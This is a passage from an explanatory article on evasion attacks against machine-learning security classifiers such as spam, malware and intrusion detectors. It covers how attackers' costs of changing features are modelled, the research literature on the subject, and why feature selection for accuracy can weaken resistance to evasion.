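# Choosing classifier features that attackers cannot cheaply change

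## Features, classifiers and evasion attacks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. In computer security, there are usually two categories, malicious and harmless. Spam filters sort email, malware detectors sort files, and intrusion detectors sort network traffic or commands. Most of these programs learn from examples. Engineers collect inputs whose category they already know and choose which properties to measure. These properties are called features, and might include the presence of a word in an email, the size of a network packet or a permission that a phone app requests. The engineers then run a training algorithm to find how the features differ between the two categories.

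Machine learning ordinarily relies on the assumption that the inputs a classifier receives in use will resemble its training data. This assumption fails in security because spammers and malware authors adapt when a filter blocks their work. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it harmless. Attackers can change some features with almost no effort, but they cannot change others without spoiling the attack.

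### One email through a spam filter

A simple spam filter can ignore grammar and word order. It has a fixed vocabulary, and each word in it is a feature, with the value 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. If the vocabulary contains "watches" and "meeting", the message "Cheap watches, order now" has the value 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, note that real filters such as SpamAssassin and SpamBayes have used this "bag-of-words" representation.

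Training then gives each feature a weight. In a naive Bayes filter, for many years the most popular kind, the score of a message is

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and the sum runs over all features. The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam. It is the same for every message, so the threshold can absorb it. Each remaining term is the weight of one feature: positive for words commoner in spam, negative for words commoner in legitimate mail. (The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each category.) If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the message.

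In an invented example, the weights are 2.0 for "cheap", 1.2 for "watches", 0.8 for "order" and 0.3 for "now", and the threshold is 3.0. A weight of 2.0 would mean the word is about seven times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

| Message | Sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap watches, order now | 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 4.3 | Blocked |
| Che4p watches, order now | 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.3 | Delivered |
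| The original plus "meeting" (−0.9) and "thesis" (−0.8) | 4.3 − 1.7 = 2.6 | Delivered |

The misspelling changes one feature from 1 to 0 because "che4p" is not in the vocabulary, though any human reader still understands it. The padding changes features with negative weights from 0 to 1. An input's evasion cost is the minimum total cost of the changes an attacker must make to turn it from detected to undetected. If each altered or added word counts as one unit, the evasion cost here is 1. The number of units assigned to each change is a modelling choice, which the next section discusses.

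Padding works on real filters too. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using just under 290,000 features. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter. The attacker needed no access to the filter, only a list of words common in ordinary English text and rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired because so many of them already appeared in spam that they made a message look more like spam. Retraining on padded messages restored both filters to roughly their original performance, but this lasts only until spammers find new words.

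Attackers still use the technique. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 padded with harmless text that the recipient never sees. The count is the security vendor's own, but a second vendor, Cisco Talos, describes the same practice. Its *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Barracuda says generative AI has made the filler free to write and different in every message.

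### Detection rates and false alarms

A classifier can miss malicious inputs or flag harmless ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold of the filter above from 3.0 to 2.5 would catch the padded message but also block more honest email about watches.

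Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this trade-off. If one input in a hundred is malicious, a program that labels everything harmless is right 99% of the time. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list unsuitable performance measures among ten common pitfalls of the field in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Each of the 30 security papers they examined had at least three of the ten.

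False positives matter so much because harmless inputs usually outnumber malicious ones. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument about intrusion detection, which he illustrated with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, even a test that finds all 100 patients will also flag about 10,000 healthy people, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same problem with a detector for malicious system commands, which produced far more false alarms than expected when run on live client data.

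Security researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at a low value, often 1%, and compare how much each classifier detects. A 1% rate is reasonable for email, where spam is plentiful. Where intrusions are rare, it would still overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Erbacher found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors had a false positive rate of about 1%, and only rare exceptions came near 0.1%.

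Fixing the false positive rate also allows fair comparisons of classifiers under attack, both within and across studies, because the threshold affects how hard evasion is. Lowd and Meek used a rate of 10%, partly because their volunteers' labels were unreliable, and found that filters set to 5% were easier to evade. This is expected, since a lower rate requires a higher threshold, and the attacker then doesn't have to lower a message's score as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a higher false positive rate may make evasion easier, but they also want the rate fixed.

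Clean accuracy is how often a classifier is right when nobody is manipulating its inputs. Resilience is how well its detection holds up under evasion attacks, and researchers measure it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, plot the detection rate at 1% false positives as the attack budget, the maximum number of words the attacker may change in one input, rises from 0 to 20.

### Feature selection without an attacker

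Few classifiers use every feature available. Feature selection means choosing which ones a classifier may use. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes text collections with vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, which pruning the most and least frequent words may cut to 15,000. The usual reasons for feature selection are unrelated to attackers. A smaller set is faster to compute, is easier for people to read, and reduces overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new data.

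Filter methods, which are unrelated to spam filters, use a statistic to score each feature without involving a classifier. One common statistic is information gain, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the category. Zhang and colleagues used it to cut a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words to 500 without significant loss of accuracy. Filter methods are fast, but as *FeatureCuts* (2025) points out, they miss features that matter only in combination.

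Wrapper methods train the actual classifier on candidate sets of features and keep the set that performs best. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Backward elimination starts with all of them and removes one at a time. Wrapper methods account for how features work together, but they require many rounds of training. Choosing 100 features out of 500 by forward selection takes about 45,000 rounds, and repeating each round on different splits of the data multiplies that number.

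Embedded methods select features during training, for example by penalising the classifier for each feature it uses. They need less computation than wrappers but work only with particular algorithms. Wrappers tend to be more accurate than embedded methods, which tend to be more accurate than filter methods, though *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) cites exceptions.

In their standard form, all of these methods evaluate features on data that no attacker has altered. The word "meeting" may be an excellent sign of legitimate mail in the training set, but a spammer can easily add it to a message.

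### Trees and ensembles

A decision tree classifies a file by applying a series of tests to single features, such as whether the file is larger than a given size, rather than by adding up weights. Each answer determines the next test until the tree reaches a verdict. At each branch, training picks the feature and cut-off that best separate the malicious examples from the harmless ones, so building a tree is an embedded form of feature selection. Changing a feature can affect the verdict only if the change crosses a cut-off, but a tiny change can be enough to reverse it.

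A random forest consists of many decision trees that vote on how to classify each example. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the training examples and considers only a random subset of features at each branch, so the trees make different mistakes and the vote cancels out some of those mistakes.

Boosted trees are trained one after another. Each new tree, usually small, corrects errors left by earlier trees, and the final score is the sum of all their outputs.

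Forests and boosted trees are both ensembles, which combine the outputs of several classifiers by voting, averaging or, in boosting, a weighted sum. Engineers first adopted them for accuracy. Later sections cover whether they are also harder to evade.

### What the attacker can touch and know

The concern here is evasion, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged, rather than poisoning, which attacks the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Poisoning happens during training and evasion after deployment. Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable. The two problems are linked in practice, because a filter that retrains often to keep up with evasion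 also takes in more of what attackers send.

An evasion attack that is easy to compute can be hard to carry out. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the real emails, programs or traffic those numbers describe. A function φ turns each object z into its feature list, φ(z) = x. An attacker may compute a list x′ that would evade the classifier, but φ usually has no inverse, and there may be no working program whose features are x′.

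In a bag-of-words email filter, a feature is easy to change in the real message, since typing "meeting" switches on the feature "meeting". Software features are much harder to change in a real program. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the malicious function must survive it, the result must look plausible to a human inspector, and the change must withstand preprocessing, such as a tool that strips unused code. Changes to the message or program also tend to alter features the attacker did not mean to change, which they call side-effect features. Hidden padding in email is a mild example, because it lowers the word score but also adds hidden text, which a filter can measure.

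Much published work skips these difficulties. Of more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years, Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 on malware, many of which described attacks only in the feature space. Estimates of evasion effort from such studies cover only edits to a list of numbers, and a real attacker may have to do more work.

Attackers are also limited by what they know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets designers test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier, but may be able to submit inputs and see how it labels them. Gray-box attacks lie in between. In security work, the attacker often knows which features the classifier uses and has data similar to its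 training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute classifier, find an input that evades it, and try that input on the real target. Zhang and colleagues simulate this with a substitute trained on only 500 emails.

The number of words an attacker needs to evade a filter is a measure of how much the attacker's knowledge helps. Lowd and Meek compared attackers who had no feedback with attackers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Their second filter was a maximum entropy model, which also sums weights but sets them to separate the two categories as well as possible.

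| Attacker's access | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Each figure is the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The maximum entropy filter was harder to evade when the attacker had no feedback, but much easier when the attacker had it. This is because the filter gave a few words very large negative weights, and a patient attacker could use feedback to find them. A claim that one classifier is more resilient than another therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knows.

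### Classification as a game

The treatment of evasion as a contest with costs on both sides goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). In its model, the classifier's owner incurs a cost for measuring each feature and for each mistake. The attacker incurs a cost for changing each feature and gains when a malicious input gets through. A rational attacker finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the input classified as benign, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.

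The classifier then accounts for that strategy. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational attacker would have disguised as exactly this one, and uses the total when it estimates how likely the message is to be spam. A message therefore becomes suspicious if it scores just below the threshold and contains many words typical of legitimate mail.

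Dalvi and colleagues tested their adversary-aware filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker gained 20 units for each delivered spam and lost one unit for each added word, so up to 20 words were worth adding. When blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as missing a spam, a plain naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages and the plain filter missed 408.

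These results depend on assumptions that favor the filter. The filter has the attacker's exact cost function and strategy, while the attacker believes that the filter is still the plain one. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic, and it probably explains much of the near-perfect recovery. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing, with the attacker learning from the filter's latest verdicts, they never reached a stable outcome. The filter began to treat words that the attacker overused as suspicious, the attacker dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as suspicious.

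The paper also suggests, without testing it experimentally, that the best set of features for a classifier designed to withstand manipulation may differ from the best set for one that is not. A word can be highly informative in last year's mail but worthless once spammers start using it. This raises the question of which features a classifier should use when some are this easy to fake.

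## How the cost of changing a feature is modelled

To compare features by how easy they are to fake, a designer needs to know what each change costs the attacker and how the costs of several changes combine. Most models start from the malicious input x that the attacker would send if there were no classifier. Any change to x has a cost, because it takes effort or makes the input less effective. For example, spam that never mentions the product may get past the classifier but won't generate sales.

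### The attacker's problem

The attacker looks for a changed input x′ that solves

minimise c(x′, x) over all x′ that the classifier labels harmless

where c(x′, x) is the cost of turning x into x′. The lowest value the attacker can reach is the evasion cost of x. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the cost as a weighted distance:

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the original input and x′ᵢ is its value after the change, so |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| is how far the attacker has moved that feature. The positive number aᵢ is the cost of moving feature i by one unit, and the sum runs over all features. For features that are either 0 or 1, such as the presence of a word, the total cost is the sum of aᵢ over the changed words. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the number of words changed. Lowd and Meek expected the product's name to have a higher cost than most words,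 because removing it hurts the sales pitch more.

The prices determine where a classifier is weakest. The invented filter from the previous section gave "Cheap watches, order now" a score of 4.3 against a threshold of 3.0, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 1.3. Suppose the changes have these prices:

| Change | Fall in score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell "cheap" | 2.0 | 3 |
| Misspell "watches" | 1.2 | 5 |
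| Misspell "order" | 0.8 | 1 |
| Misspell "now" | 0.3 | 1 |
| Add "meeting" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Add "thesis" | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If every change costs 1, the best attack is to misspell "cheap". With the costs in the table, that change costs 3, while adding "meeting" and "thesis" costs 1 in total and lowers the score by 1.7.

When features can take any value and the classifier is a weighted sum, the attacker needs to change only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it. Word features can change only once each, so the attacker has to find the best combination of changes. Dalvi and colleagues showed that this is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a limited weight. Nobody knows an exact method for solving that problem that is always fast, so they rounded the weights to get a close approximation quickly.

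### Attack budgets and query budgets

Real attackers give up at some point, so Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, set two limits. The attack budget caps the cost of the changes. If the lowest-cost evasion the attacker can find exceeds this budget, the attacker sends the original input unchanged. The query budget caps the number of test inputs the attacker can submit to see how the classifier labels them. Queries are limited because each one may require sending out a real batch of email.

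An attacker can change fewer words by sending the filter more queries, and vice versa. Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who starts from a legitimate email that the filter delivers and turns it back, step by step, into the intended spam. At each step, the spammer undoes one change or replaces two changes with one, and keeps the result if the filter still delivers it. Every change had a cost of 1. The table gives the median number of words changed, with median queries in brackets, for the two filters trained on Hotmail messages.

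| Words the spammer tries | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 (261,000) | 10 (119,000) |
| The 1,000 most common of these | 34 (25,000) | 12 (10,000) |

With the short list, the spammer needed at most a tenth as many queries, but had to make about 50% more changes to get past naive Bayes. A provider that limits test messages can therefore raise the evasion cost without changing the filter. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a useful starting point (16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy). In the remaining runs, the cost was never more than 50% above the true minimum.

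Zhang and colleagues also use a version of the problem that swaps the goal and the limit. The attacker fixes a budget and looks for the x′ with the lowest suspicion score within that budget. This suits an attacker who has only a substitute for the real classifier, because an input that barely passes the substitute will often fail against the real one.

Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of distance is also an assumption. Adding up absolute changes, as Lowd and Meek do, suits an attacker who finds it easier to change a few features a lot. Adding up squared changes penalises large changes disproportionately, so it suits an attacker who finds it easier to change many features slightly.

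### Interchangeable features

Li and Vorobeychik wrote in 2014 that all work on adversarial classification since Lowd and Meek had used their cost function or a variation of it. They objected that this function assigns too high a cost to replacing one feature with an equivalent one. Spammers, for example, can write "cash" instead of "money" or swap two letters in a word. On a Unix system, `cp file1 file2` and `cat file1 > file2` both copy a file, so a detector trained to look for one command can miss the other.

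Their substitution cost groups interchangeable features into classes:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, with the minimum over those j in Fᵢ for which x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ

Fᵢ is the class of features that can stand in for feature i, including i itself. The condition x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ restricts the choice to features the attacker has changed. For each feature i, the formula finds the changed feature in Fᵢ whose new value is closest to the old value of i, and counts only the remaining difference as cost. If no feature in Fᵢ has changed, the cost for i is zero.

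Suppose the vocabulary contains both "clearance" and the misspelling "claerance", and all prices are 1. The original message contains only the correct spelling, so respelling the word changes its two features from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The distance cost is |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2. Under the substitution cost, both differences are 0, because "clearance" had the value 1 and its stand-in now has the value 1, while "claerance" had the value 0 and its stand-in now has the value 0.

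| Change to the message | Distance cost | Substitution cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "clearance" | 1 | 1 |
| Respell it "claerance" | 2 | 0 |

The distance cost ranks these changes the wrong way round for a spammer, who loses more by deleting the word than by misspelling it. (The figure of 2 depends on both spellings being features. If "claerance" were missing from the vocabulary, the filter would register only a deletion, at a cost of 1.)

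A cost of 0 is too low, however, if some readers distrust misspelled offers. The result also depends on who defines the classes and how broadly. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, which the next section covers, larger classes lowered the cost of evasion.

### Hardness of evasion

Evasion cost applies to a single input. To compare classifiers, researchers average it over a set of malicious inputs and call the result the classifier's hardness of evasion. If the features are words and each change has a cost of 1, hardness of evasion is the minimum number of words a spammer must change per message, averaged over the set.

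Suppose the invented filter also includes the words "replica", with a weight of 1.9, and "free", with a weight of 1.6, and the threshold stays at 3.0. "Shipping" is not in the vocabulary, so it has no effect.

| Spam message | Score | Fall needed | Fewest changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap watches, order now | 4.3 | 1.3 | "cheap" (2.0) | 1 |
| Cheap replica watches, free shipping | 6.7 | 3.7 | "cheap", "replica" (3.9) | 2 |
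| Cheap replica watches, free shipping, order now | 7.8 | 4.8 | "cheap", "replica", "free" (5.5) | 3 |

The hardness of evasion is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 words. Because every change costs the same, the spammer makes the changes with the largest effect first.

A few messages with very high evasion costs can raise the average and make a filter look hard to evade, even if most spam gets past it at low cost. In Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes runs with the full dictionary, the median cost was 23 words but the highest was 723.

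### Changes that work in only one direction

Lowd and Meek's formula uses the same cost aᵢ for raising and lowering a feature, but in many file formats these are very different tasks. Zhang and colleagues studied a detector for malicious PDF files whose features count how often each of 114 keywords occurs. Each keyword belongs to an object embedded in the file, such as a page layout or a script. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but the format's versioning mechanism makes it easy to add new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the constraint x ≤ x′, which prevents any feature from falling below its original value and so makes the cost of lowering it infinite.

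*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) models cost more flexibly, giving each numeric feature one cost per unit of increase and another per unit of decrease.

One-way constraints can make evasion much harder. If the spammer in the example above could add words but not alter existing ones, adding "meeting" and "thesis" would lower a score by at most 1.7. The first message would then need 2 changes instead of 1, and the other two could not get through. The average number of changes over all three messages would be undefined, so a study with such constraints also needs to report how many inputs cannot be altered to evade the classifier.

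### Side effects

All the formulas so far add up a separate cost for each feature, which assumes that the attacker can change each one independently. But a single action on a real file or network connection often changes several features at once. Suppose a connection has 10 packets of 100 bytes each, and the attacker adds 10 packets of 500 bytes. The packet count rises from 10 to 20, the total size from 1,000 to 6,000 bytes, and the mean size from 100 to 300 bytes. The formulas would count three costs for this one action. They would also allow impossible combinations, such as the new mean with the old count and total.

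Software has the same problem in a less predictable form. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a system function call that the classifier treats as harmless. The program will run only if the attacker also supplies valid parameters and imports the code the call depends on, and these additions alter other features. If the attacker aims for the feature list x + δ, the result is x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. Calculating η in advance is generally infeasible, and inserting the same code into two different programs can produce different side effects.

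Assigning a separate cost to each feature can therefore make evasion look easier or harder than it is. In a hypothetical case, a function call lowers the suspicion score by 0.9, but the import it needs raises the score by 0.6 and a required permission raises it by another 0.5. Considered alone, the call looks like an easy way to evade the detector, but adding it raises the score by 0.2 overall. Evasion looks harder than it is when a block of code copied from a harmless app brings ten harmless-looking features with it, because the model counts ten changes although the attacker made only one insertion.

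Overestimating the cost of changing a feature is more dangerous for a defender than underestimating it, because it makes a classifier look safer than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if there is a matching attack on the feature list. If no change to the list within the attacker's cost limit evades the classifier, no real attack within that limit does either, provided the modelled costs and constraints do not rule out anything an attacker could actually do. An evasion found only on the feature list proves much less, because it may not correspond to any real attack.

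*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that existing attacks that modify real packets include no check that the modified traffic still does its malicious job. The costs reported for these attacks may therefore be based partly on evasions that are useless to an attacker.

### How people edit spam to pass a filter

The models also assume that attackers find the lowest-cost evasion. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) tested how people actually try to evade a filter. The study recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person did one or two tasks, for a total of 482. In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to edit it so that it would pass a hidden filter while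 staying close to the original. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with 500 word features and about 91% accuracy.

After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the email. If the email had passed, they also saw a score, which was higher when the edits cost less. For each task, the experimenters randomly chose the distance cost or the substitution cost, without telling the participant which. They counted synonyms and changes of one or two characters as substitutions. In some randomly chosen tasks, the filter reversed its verdict 10% of the time. Participants earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

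The table shows the average scores, which the researchers rescaled for each email so that the worst attempt got 10 and the best got 100.

| Filter | Distance cost | Substitution cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always consistent | 24.0 | 30.1 |
| Reverses 10% of verdicts | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The consistent filter blocked 77% of attempts and the inconsistent one blocked 82%. If participants had edited equally well in both conditions, the random reversals would have lowered the share of blocked emails to about 72%, so the unreliable feedback must have made their edits considerably worse. This suggests that a query budget should account for how reliable the answers are as well as how many the attacker gets.

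Participants got better at passing the filter with practice, but there was little sign that they learned to do so at lower cost, by keeping the emails closer to the original. A model that assumes every attacker finds the minimum-cost evasion therefore overstates what people like these can do in 20 attempts, though it is still a sensible worst case.

About half of the edits were substitutions, as the substitution cost model would predict. However, synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while changes of one or two characters made up over 45%. Some of these small changes were probably coincidental, because many short words differ by only a letter or two, but more than a fifth of the two-character changes produced strings that are not in the dictionary. Grouping features by respelling seems to describe this behaviour much better than grouping them by synonym.

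Emails were also harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of their words as features. In the tasks with the inconsistent filter, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. This finding rests on only ten emails, which differed in other ways too.

The experiment could not show whether the assumed costs are right, because the researchers built them into the scoring. Participants lost points for changing words, but no customer decided whether to trust a misspelled offer. The participants also were not spammers. Ke and colleagues justified using people by assuming that evasion is largely manual work, and in 2016 they knew of no general-purpose tools that automated it.

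### Who sets the prices

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the costs themselves. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, also tried a cost of 0.1 units per added character instead of one unit per added word, which let the attacker add 200 characters instead of 20 words. This made little difference, as the plain filter still missed 477 of the 481 spam messages. Almost any set of costs would have led to the same conclusion with a budget that large, but the choice of costs matters more when the budget is small enough to stop some attacks.

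Kireev and colleagues propose measuring the cost of changing a feature in money. In their study of a detector for automated Twitter accounts, they assumed that an attacker can buy older accounts, likes and retweets on illicit markets. For payment fraud, they put prices on changing the type of card, the email domain and the device. Measuring cost in money also lets the attack budget vary with the value of the input, since a fraudster can afford to spend more on disguising a $2,000 transaction than a $200 one. The researchers set the budget for each input to the expected gain minus the profit the attacker insists on. They found that a defence built around one fixed budget for all inputs can make a classifier more vulnerable to attackers who target the most valuable inputs.

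Attackers usually know their own costs, but defenders have to guess them. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound, because a classifier that withstands an attacker who pays $1 per change will also withstand one who pays $2 and has the same budget. It is hard to be sure that an estimate is a lower bound. Even if each individual price is right, the estimated total can be too high when changing one feature also changes others. Kireev and colleagues did not model these side effects. They chose features without mutual dependencies and treated them as independent.

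A lower bound can also become invalid over time. Ke and colleagues' assumption of manual evasion is badly outdated now that spammers use generative AI to write their filler. When a tool like this makes a change cheaper, a classifier's evasion cost falls even though the classifier has not changed. Cost estimates therefore need regular review, just as training data does.

A defence may still work when the estimated costs of changing features are somewhat wrong. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, tested a defence that simulates evasions of the current classifier, adds them to the training data as malicious examples and retrains, repeating until the simulation finds no new evasions. This usually took between 5 and 20 rounds. The defence held up well in several tests where the real attacker behaved differently from the simulated one. But it still needs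 an initial model of the attacker, and success with several inaccurate models doesn't guarantee success with all of them.

Designers can also avoid guessing exact costs. They can rate network features by how easily an attacker can change them, as the Perturb-ability Score (described in a later section) does, or measure the costs directly, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya.

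## Why accuracy and resilience pull apart

Ordinary feature selection looks for the smallest set of features that keeps accuracy high on data no attacker has altered, without considering how hard the classifier is to evade. It therefore tends to discard redundant features, whose information other features already supply. But redundancy helps against an attacker, because a spammer who disguises one sign of spam still has to deal with the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that a spam filter with a smaller vocabulary may be just as accurate when nobody is attacking but do much worse under attack.

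### How redundancy raises the evasion cost

Suppose six words almost always appear together in spam and almost never in legitimate mail, so any two of them identify spam as well as all six. One filter uses two of the words, each with a weight of 3. Another uses all six, each with a weight of 1. Both have a threshold of 3.5 and give typical spam a score of 6, so they are equally accurate on unaltered mail. A spammer can get past the first filter by misspelling one word, which lowers the score to 3, but has to misspell three words to get past the second.

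Discarding features also makes substitution easier, as Li and Vorobeychik argue. If a selection method keeps "money" but drops "cash" because the two words carry much the same information, an attacker can write "cash" instead and the filter will ignore it.

### The best number of features under attack

Machine learning textbooks describe two sources of error: models that are too simple and models that overfit. Li and Vorobeychik add a third, evasion. Using fewer features reduces overfitting but can make evasion worse. They tested this on three datasets, with five rounds of training and testing on each.

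| Dataset | Training / test examples per round | Features available | Numbers of features tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 / 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the two categories and kept the highest ones. Four classifiers used these same features: naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines. A support vector machine places the boundary between categories as far as it can from the nearest training examples. One of the two used a straight boundary, and the other could use a curved one. A simulated attacker altered the malicious test inputs with an extended version of Lowd and Meek's search, within a query budget and an attack budget.

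Without an attacker, the error usually stopped falling once the classifier had a certain number of features. Under attack, this number tended to be higher, with both the distance cost and the substitution cost. A designer who expects evasion should therefore keep more features than work best in tests without an attacker, even at some risk of overfitting. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. Substitution could raise the error further, especially when the classes of interchangeable words were large.

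The ranking scored each feature separately, so it did not specifically remove redundant ones. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having fewer features, but a more careful selection method changes more than the number of features.

### Counting changes per feature

In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained logistic regression classifiers, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, and selected features with LASSO, an embedded method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer features.

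Bao and colleagues then simulated white-box attackers looking for the smallest change that would reverse each verdict. They measured the size of a change in three ways:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all features.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

In one test, classifiers distinguished handwritten sevens from nines, using each of an image's 784 pixels as a feature. Cutting the number of features from 784 to 10 reduced the L1 change needed for evasion to about a third, in line with the earlier work. The L2 change stayed roughly constant except in the smallest model, where it was lower. The L∞ change increased.

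Bao and colleagues consider the raw L1 and L2 comparisons unfair, because the same total change is a larger share of a smaller input. They therefore divide each distance by the most it could be when every feature ranges from 0 to 1. With f features, this maximum is f for L1, √f for L2 and 1 for L∞. On this relative measure, the 10-pixel classifier was harder to evade in every case, by factors of 4, 7 and 10. (The factor of 4 does not fit the raw L1 result. If the total change fell to a third while the number of features fell 78-fold, the relative change should have risen about 26-fold. Either way, it went up.)

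In the six-word example, dividing by the number of features makes the two filters tie, because one misspelling out of two words and three out of six are both half. But three misspellings still take more work than one and do more damage to the sales pitch, so the absolute count is the better estimate of how hard each filter is to evade here.

The relative measure could still matter if the defender also screens for inputs that look altered. Bao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between altered and clean inputs grew as the number of features fell, and concluded that attacks become easier to detect. But the distance between two sets of clean inputs grew at about the same rate, so the altered inputs stood out no more than before relative to ordinary variation.

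They also measured how much the smaller feature sets reduced accuracy. Their security score is the average of the three relative distances, and the table compares each reduced classifier with one that uses all the features.

| Dataset | Features kept | Security score | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
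| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | about 1.7 times | 0.3% |

Because the score averages relative distances, a fivefold rise does not mean that an attacker has to do five times as much work.

### Few large changes or many small ones

Rescaling cannot explain the L∞ result, because that measure needs no rescaling. The 10-pixel classifier did withstand shifts ten times as large. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that depends on how the attacker spreads the changes.

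Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and an attacker has to lower the score by s. If the attacker wants to minimise the total change across all features, the best option is to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, by s / max |wᵢ|. If the attacker can instead shift every feature by up to ε, each shift lowers the score by up to ε|wᵢ|, so the smallest sufficient ε is s / Σ |wᵢ|.

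The table applies both formulas to the six-word example, treating the words as features that can take any value. The score has to fall by 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. The third filter has 20 extra words that don't appear in the message, each with a weight of −0.2.

| Filter | Largest weight | Sum of absolute weights | Total change needed | Shift needed in every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 3 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
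| Six words | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| Six words plus 20 weak ones | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

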